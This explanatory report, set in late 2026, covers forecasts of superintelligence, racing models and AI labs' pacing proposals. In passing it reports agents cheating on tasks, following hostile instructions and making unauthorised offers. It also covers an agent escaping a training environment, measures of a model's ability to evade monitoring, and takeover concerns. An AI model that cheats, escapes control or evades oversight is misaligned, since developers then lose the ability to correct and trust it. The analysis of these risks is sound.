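If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms, and researchers mainly contribute the algorithms. To double the total growth rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they normally supply half the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds.

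Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling the output with the same computing would take nine times as much labour. Because the easiest discoveries come first, she raises her rough estimate to ten times. Each researcher would have to do about ten days' work every day. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated a 12-fold speed-up, which Cotra thinks fits her estimate surprisingly well.

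In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) does not believe the polls, which staff answered with emoji reactions on Slack. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of computing for the best agents. Tadepalli estimates that this implies AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

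The OpenAI survey compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers, so it understates AI's total contribution. It also covered a different company. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 10 is so large that these differences probably can't explain all of it. People also have to think harder about value when they weigh a trade-off than when they choose an emoji.

Tadepalli's other explanation for the acceleration is faster growth in computing for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out this one. A company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more chips to test their ideas. In a model that Tadepalli uses, doubling experimental computing relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no additional help from AI.

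Randomised experiments avoid some of the problems with self-reports. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more with this kind of work. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task that had a clear measure of success. It also compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

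Forecasting superintelligence also requires assuming that a superhuman AI researcher would soon produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli notes that METR's study provides no evidence about this step. An AI that designs excellent training methods may still need data from hospitals, courts and factories, which it can't get by running more code. Supporters of the assumption reply that such an AI could also invent ways to learn from less data. That may well be right, but it is a separate prediction, and people who already doubted it have no new reason to change their minds.

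### METR's task lengths

Before the Anthropic study, METR's best-known measurement was the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate changes with the time the professionals took, and the 50% time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

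METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of GPT-5, from August 2025, at about two hours and 17 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that by November 2026, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon.

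Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes about 5.6 doublings of the horizon. If each doubling continues to take 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working year in mid-2028. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a slower long-run average of about 210 days per doubling as of August 2025. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year in early 2030.

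Errors in the measured horizons have a fairly small effect on the forecast. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the differences in people's working speeds would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Because the horizons are growing so fast, that would shift the date they reach a working year by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

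Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked. The relationship is steadier for longer tasks, so this criticism applies less to recent growth.

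Measurements are less reliable for the longest tasks. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks for the November update, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on many of them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents also do substantially worse when people rather than software judge the whole result, such as whether a colleague could use the code.

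That weakness matters for forecasts of automated research, because choosing a research question takes a lot of judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam finds an even larger gap between benchmarks and real work. He estimates that at 80% reliability, the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. If both horizons grew at the same rate, this gap would delay each milestone by about 25 months. Naam thinks the horizon for real work is growing more slowly, in which case the delay would keep increasing.

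Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace researchers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called this a "huge" weakness of their older method, which is why they looked for other measures. The time horizon is good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but using it to forecast a date for superintelligence also requires a guess about how long the tasks would need to be.

### Why others expect a longer wait

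Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, 13 years after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he argued that current AI lacks important abilities that people use in most jobs, and that developing them will take far more computing and data. He also doubted that software alone could cause an explosion in AI progress. If experiments limit research, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

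Cotra's model is a partial answer to this argument, because it includes experimental computing and still allows large gains if better researchers choose better experiments. Lorica reports that METR's team also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Cotra's conclusion depends on how easily labour can replace computing. Under her square-root rule, a hundred times as much labour produces ten times as much research. If research needed labour and computing in nearly fixed proportions, the same increase in labour alone might produce hardly any more research.

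Erdil's median is 2040, but he also gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. A government that planned only for 2040 would be ignoring that risk.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) don't give a date for superintelligence. They expect AI's abilities to improve quickly but its effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but they would still need clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how society could safely shorten the trials, and they criticise people who assume that superintelligence will simply remove such obstacles.

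Their position builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay describes areas where mistakes are dangerous and organisations still use simple statistical methods decades after researchers invented better ones. It gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

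People who expect faster progress reply that an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals to change. Its engineers can adopt a new model the day they finish it, and no regulator has to approve each experiment. This is a good argument that superintelligence could first exist sooner, but a much weaker one that it would soon transform medicine or government, the main concern of Kapoor and colleagues. For example, superintelligence could exist in 2028 while patients still waited until 2035 for most of the drugs it discovered.

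Kapoor and colleagues also question how close AI is to doing research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. Laboratories have released stronger models since then, so the result may be out of date. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly, and a run of accepted papers would weaken their case considerably.

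Some people expect even faster progress than the AI Futures Project does. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in November that AI could take over within six to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz himself considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but thinks some people have been too quick to treat it as the expected outcome. Small differences in acceleration compound, so two people who interpret the same data almost identically can forecast dates years apart.

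### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most recent forecasts of AI's abilities predicted slower progress than actually occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened. The table shows several of these predictions and adds a well-known one by Elon Musk.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
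|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025: FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most panel forecasters: METR horizon at 80% reliability | Three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
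| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025: largest AI company's annual revenue rate | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any single person | Around the end of 2025 | Had not happened |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated AI more than AI experts did. The most striking result was in mathematics, where the typical researcher's forecast about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems chosen in 2000, was wrong by about 28 years. Todd had given such a breakthrough only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

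These results are a strong reason to distrust anyone who rejects short forecasts simply because they sound extreme. But the results mostly cover tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on growth or employment by now. A forecast of superintelligence based only on the benchmark results would probably be too early, and one based only on the employment figures would probably be too late.

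The AI Futures Project has a good record but has changed its forecasts several times. When its members published their scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year, though their medians were later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved it to mid-2028. Todd cites the group's estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of its time. At that pace, events it placed two years after publication would take about 2.2 to 2.9 years.

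Legg's forecast has changed much less. In a 2011 interview, he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he now puts the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 slightly above 50%. We should soon be able to check this forecast if people can agree on what counts as minimal AGI.

### What forecasters have to gain

Early dates help company leaders raise money and recruit. Zuckerberg has to persuade investors to accept at least $135 billion of capital spending this year, and Wu sells the computing power that superintelligence would need. A vague early date is especially useful because it is hard to prove wrong. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and almost any outcome would be consistent with that forecast.

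Leaders also know things that outsiders don't, including how good their unreleased models are. Todd finds that they were only slightly too optimistic, and their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. Applying the same ratio to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would give a range from late 2028 to 2035. This extrapolates far beyond Todd's evidence, which is mostly about short predictions.

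Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI, Cotra reports. This is more credible than a claim made on a podcast, because investors can sue over misleading filings and lawyers therefore check them much more carefully. But the statement also makes the company sound valuable, and because it says "may", it could be true even if Anthropic doesn't meet the threshold soon.

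Independent forecasters have interests too. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow frontier development, and an early date makes that more urgent. Kapoor and colleagues published their article to launch an organisation that studies bottlenecks. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and both groups explain their reasoning in enough detail for others to find mistakes, which few company leaders do.

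### A date for personal superintelligence

Hardly anyone forecasts personal superintelligence itself. Zuckerberg predicts superintelligence in the next few years and billions of agents within five, but the second prediction doesn't require those agents to be superintelligent. A forecast needs two parts: when the capability will exist, and how much later people will be able to use it. As a formula,

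date of personal superintelligence = date of capability + the longest of three delays,

where the delays are the time until it is affordable, the time until people have good reason to trust it, and the time until a company releases it. Only the longest counts because all three can pass at once.

Affordability is the easiest to estimate. Suppose the first superintelligence costs as much to use as the agents that OpenAI's median researcher runs, which is 3,600 times the price of a $20 monthly subscription. Its cost would fall to $20 a month in 3.2 years if it fell 13-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, or in 5.9 years if it fell fourfold a year, which is the minimum from Genewein and colleagues.

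If top-expert-dominating AI arrived at the end of 2027, it would become affordable between early 2031 and late 2033. If it arrived in 2040, the range would be 2043 to 2046. These dates depend on an assumed starting price. A superintelligence might quickly find ways to run itself more cheaply, but the first one could easily cost a hundred times the assumed price, which would add 1.8 to 3.3 years.

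It could take longer than that for people to trust a superintelligent agent. Agents still make unauthorised offers, cheat on some tasks and follow hostile instructions, and a superintelligent one could do more damage with each mistake. It is even harder to predict when one will be released, because that depends on a few companies and governments.

Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and, if it does, a 50% chance of being affordable, trusted and released by 2031 should give that whole sequence a 25% chance. The overall chance by 2031 would be somewhat higher, because a later breakthrough could still be in time.

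Zuckerberg's five-year forecast also ends in 2031. Growing from 10 million Muse users to 2 billion by then would mean doubling about every eight months. That is fast but possible, since ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in just over three years and Meta's apps already have 3.64 billion daily users. Most of the 2 billion users' agents could run on small, cheap models that book restaurants and sort email, so Zuckerberg could be right about the number of agents even if superintelligence existed only in a laboratory.

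## Whether competition brings the date forward

Competition could bring superintelligence closer or delay it. It leads AI companies to spend more, which speeds up their research, and to release models sooner. But it also divides the world's AI chips among companies that lose time by repeating one another's experiments and hiding their results.

### How rivalry helps and hinders research

A company that expects a competitor to buy more chips has a strong reason to buy more itself, and the four largest spenders raised their capital expenditure by 84% in a year. Knowledge also spreads quickly between companies. Zuckerberg wrote in his August essay for Meta that competitors copy innovations within months, and researchers who change employers remember which experiments failed.

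Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic tries to use its position to start what he calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy its safety practices because customers and job candidates reward companies that have them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

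Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races to superintelligence to lead a race on safety, and so draws its competitors into both races. He considers this a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being first, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

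Earlier releases probably affect the date of superintelligence less than they seem to. In December, Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A competitor's launch might push Anthropic to release the November model sooner, but that model already exists. Releasing it sooner would earn Anthropic more money for the next one.

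Splitting the chips among rivals also does limited damage to the training of a single model. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. If an H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would need 29 days for 10²⁶. Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, with the computing power of 818,000 H100s, would need less than four. Five rivals can therefore each train a model of this size. The main loss from not pooling their chips is that each can run fewer experiments, and many of those probably duplicate a rival's.

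### A simple model

Suppose that superintelligence needs M times the effective compute that one leading laboratory has today, and that effective compute grows g-fold a year. The wait in years is then

T = ln M ÷ ln g.

Nobody knows M, so 100 is only an illustration. Genewein and colleagues estimate g at 11.25 before rounding, which gives a wait of 1.9 years. The wait hardly depends on the exact growth rate, since 12-fold growth also gives 1.9 years and ninefold growth gives 2.1. It depends much more on M, and doubles if superintelligence needs 10,000 times today's effective compute rather than 100.

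The growth rate may not stay constant either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI ability rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the speedup began in April 2024. The index measures test results, not computing, so its growth rate can't replace g in the formula. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, and another new method could change the pace again.

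The table applies the formula to several changes, one at a time unless noted. In the slower-spending cases, spending grows 1.5-fold a year instead of the 2.5-fold that Genewein and colleagues estimate. The 1.5-fold figure is a guess at how fast companies would increase spending with less competition.

| Case | Years to 100 times | Years to 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Present growth | 1.9 | 3.8 |
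| The laboratory gives half its research computing to users | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Five equal laboratories pool their computing | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Spending grows more slowly | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Five laboratories pool their computing and spending grows more slowly | 1.6 | 4.0 |

If five rival laboratories merged, pooling would bring superintelligence forward by eight months, however far away it is, because pooling happens only once. But a merged laboratory under little pressure would spend more slowly, and the resulting delay grows over time. The delay would be six months if superintelligence needs 100 times today's effective compute and a year if it needs 10,000 times. The merged laboratory would therefore reach the nearer target four months before the five rivals, but the further one two months after them. Both would arrive at the same time if the target were about 2,000 times today's effective compute.

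This comparison starts with the chips that exist now, which companies bought in large part because of rivalry. Over the whole history of the field, competition has had a long time to raise spending, so it has probably brought superintelligence closer. If superintelligence is near, more competition from now on would have much less time to raise spending, and it is much less clear that it would bring the date forward.

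In the table, giving half the computing to users delays a laboratory by only about three months, but that estimate is too low if experiments limit research. Under Cotra's rule, in which research output rises with the square root of experimental computing, half the chips would produce 71% as much research. Algorithms would improve about 2.2-fold a year instead of threefold, and the delay would grow to more than seven months. To make up the lost time, users' payments would have to raise the growth in the laboratory's spending from 2.5-fold to about fivefold a year. A popular agent is therefore more likely to slow a laboratory's research over the next two years than to speed it up, though that could easily change over ten years.

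### What self-improvement changes

The formula assumes that progress in AI doesn't speed up further progress. Suppose instead that each tenfold gain in effective compute makes the next one take half as long, because better AI does more of the research. The first tenfold gain would take 11.4 months and the second 5.7, so the laboratory would reach 100 times its starting effective compute in 17 months instead of 23. If the pattern continued, effective compute would become infinite before the end of the second year. That can't happen, so some shortage would have to end the pattern first, but the model can't be used to predict when.

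Self-improvement also makes a short lead matter much more. A laboratory with half the leader's effective compute is 3.4 months behind at present growth rates. If those rates held, it would still have half as much when the leader's effective compute had grown 100-fold. With the acceleration in this example, it would have only a quarter. A delay of the same length therefore sets a company back further when AI is doing the research, which makes it harder for any company to stop and check its work.

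### Zuckerberg's dilemma

In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg describes the same pressure. Once AI can improve itself, he writes, any laboratory that doesn't let its AI direct a substantial amount of compute towards self-improvement will fall behind. He suggests that a self-improving system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. It could then be more powerful than everyone else combined while using only 1% of the world's compute.

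He hopes that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another, but he sees no good reason to expect their systems to be benevolent. His main answer is to build a lot of computing capacity. Meta, its competitors and cloud companies would then have enough to stay competitive at self-improvement while still devoting a large majority of it to people's own goals.

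Suppose 80% of the world's compute serves people and 20% goes to self-improvement. If the self-improving systems become 100 times as efficient and the other systems don't improve, self-improvement will have 96% of all effective compute. If every laboratory instead installs the improved software on all its machines at once, people keep their 80%. Zuckerberg's answer therefore depends on how quickly the improvements reach the public, which a promise about how to divide the chips doesn't determine. Companies would have a good reason to share the better software because customers would pay for it, but they might also hold it back for testing or for their own research.

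Laboratories may also find it hard to keep most of their compute working on people's goals. If two laboratories of equal size give 20% and 40% of their compute to self-improvement, the square-root rule implies that the second gets about 1.4 times as much research from it. The first could catch up by doubling its share, but then the second would have a reason to raise its own. A laboratory with twice as many chips could keep up without changing its share, which explains why Zuckerberg wants to build so much. But other laboratories can build more too, and the extra chips would bring superintelligence closer.

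Zuckerberg also writes that an AI engaged in self-improvement is "by definition" advancing its own goals, but it could be advancing its developer's. Alibaba's model spent a month improving its own training to achieve a higher score, which was what Alibaba wanted. The danger is that such a system might acquire other goals unnoticed, and giving the public more compute wouldn't reveal them. Zuckerberg does want laboratories to watch for harmful behaviour and coordinate if they find it, which would require them to slow down together.

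### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal account of why that is hard. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

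A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others choose.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so more teams or more enmity mean less safety. If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

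The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated with the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues. At this value, a team that drops all precautions gains an advantage equal to the most able team's lead over the least able.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
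| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their competitors are. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, and a leader that knows a competitor is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. More teams usually raise the risk too, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, a larger group is less likely to have a weak and reckless winner.

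A higher score can stand for an earlier finish, although the model doesn't include dates. When e = 1 and no team's ability is known, going from two teams to five raises the winner's average score from 0.17 to 0.63. About a third of the gain comes from ability, since the best of five teams is usually better than the best of two. The rest comes from lower safety. If real companies behaved like this, competition would bring the date forward mostly by making them less careful.

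Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful, however. In the model, the race has one winner and only the winner's precautions count, but leading companies are now months apart and any of them could cause an accident. Safety also always slows a team down in the model. A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* replied that teams may need some safety for their AI to work at all in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Customers avoid agents that delete their emails, which gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary mistakes, but a much weaker one to prevent a rare catastrophe that their customers have never seen.

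In later models, companies choose more than once. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues found that when companies can win soon, those that ignore safety win and society is worse off, which supports regulation. When winning took longer, regulation helped under some conditions and did harm under others. Whether regulation helps may therefore depend on how soon superintelligence could arrive, which forecasters disagree about.

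### Whether companies have cut safety testing

Some evidence suggests that companies trade safety for speed. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

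That reply may be right about tests that a computer can run, but it doesn't address abilities that took people two months to find. In the same month, OpenAI changed its safety policy so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which is very close to what the teams in the race model do. Meta released Muse Wonder before publishing its full safety report.

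Some companies have also paused their work. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). So companies don't cut safety as far as their competitors would tolerate. But most of the known pauses lasted weeks and followed an accident.

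Shorter testing brings a product's release forward by months, but it doesn't necessarily bring superintelligence forward by as much, because a laboratory can train its next model while it tests the current one. Testing time has more effect on when superintelligence arrives if the laboratory uses the untested model for its own research, and the newest proposals for slowing down concentrate on this internal use.

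### The pacing proposals

The companies now complain about the race in public. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that the incentives of commercial and national competition were "hard to escape". By September, Pachocki believed no laboratory could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The same month, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would try to coordinate with China. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Current models are strong enough, and he believes an extra year or two of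 work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make the danger worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of the man whose company is ahead. His suspicion is reasonable, but whether a limit favors the leader depends on its form. Requiring every company to wait the same time between models would preserve the leader's lead, while capping ability at the same level for everyone would stop the leader first and let the others catch up.

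OpenAI prefers limits on ability. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki proposed perplexity as the common measure. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

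A week later, on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of having no limits. That is fair for now, because a limit without a number doesn't rule out any model OpenAI has built or plans to build.

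Publishing the scores was still a real concession. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the race model, this kind of openness can make everyone less careful. But the teams in that model can't make agreements, and real companies would need to know one another's position to keep an agreement.

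Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the pre-training losses of the company's own models and agreed that laboratories must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, but described three problems with using loss as a limit. The first is that loss measures only pre-training and misses what models learn afterwards from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

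A company could also easily change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model less able. A limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are better, but the last two are harder to define, and METR's study of Anthropic shows how much estimates of research speed can vary.

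Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Parekh reports that the company will also delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't think the delay would hurt the company much.

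That may be because the delay is so short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He supposes that AI needs six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months. Even that overstates the delay, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

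### The courts and Congress

Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

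The suit helps explain why Pachocki proposed that each laboratory adopt the limits individually. A company that decides by itself to wait 14 days is legally much safer than four companies that promise one another to wait, but it has no assurance that the others will do the same. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could be enough for shared safety tests, but a binding limit on everyone's models would probably need a law.

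Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest such bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) objects to how much current AI the bill would cover, and reports that Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. That makes some law on pacing more likely, but President Trump could still veto it.

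In the earlier example of self-improvement, the narrower ban would restore the slower path and postpone the hundredfold mark by about six months. The delay would be longer if superintelligence were further away. The ban would also need a limit on how much AI can help with research, since agents already write code and run experiments at every leading laboratory. A pause on all frontier training would be easier to define and would postpone superintelligence for longer, but it would also delay medicines and other benefits.

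### Whether China would slow down

The most common objection to such delays is that Chinese companies would carry on, which is why Zuckerberg opposes even a month's delay. Amodei also rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If nothing slowed the Chinese companies, one legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most or all of the three-month lead Raschka measured, and six would far exceed it.

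If the leader slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy, and they are short of chips. Amodei wants to combine pacing with stricter export controls, and Mowshowitz supports the three export-control bills Amodei recommends. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would lose sales under such controls, has opposed Amodei on China all year. Export controls could plausibly delay Chinese laboratories by months, about as long as the waits Amodei proposes.

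Zuckerberg allows in the Meta essay that American laboratories may sometimes extend their lead by more than a few months, and that taking longer over new risks could then be safer. He and Amodei therefore disagree partly about the size of the lead, and both could accept waiting longer in years when it is larger.

China could also agree to slow down. Its government has as much to fear as any other from AI that escapes control, and EA Forum's *AI race* warns that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely. Amodei welcomes the hotline that the United States and China have set up for reporting AI incidents. A limit would be harder to agree on, though, because each side would need to check that the other was keeping it. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, but they can't show whether the computers inside are serving customers or training the next model.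 An inspector would have to be in the laboratory to check a 14-day wait, and neither government has yet offered to let the other's inspectors in.
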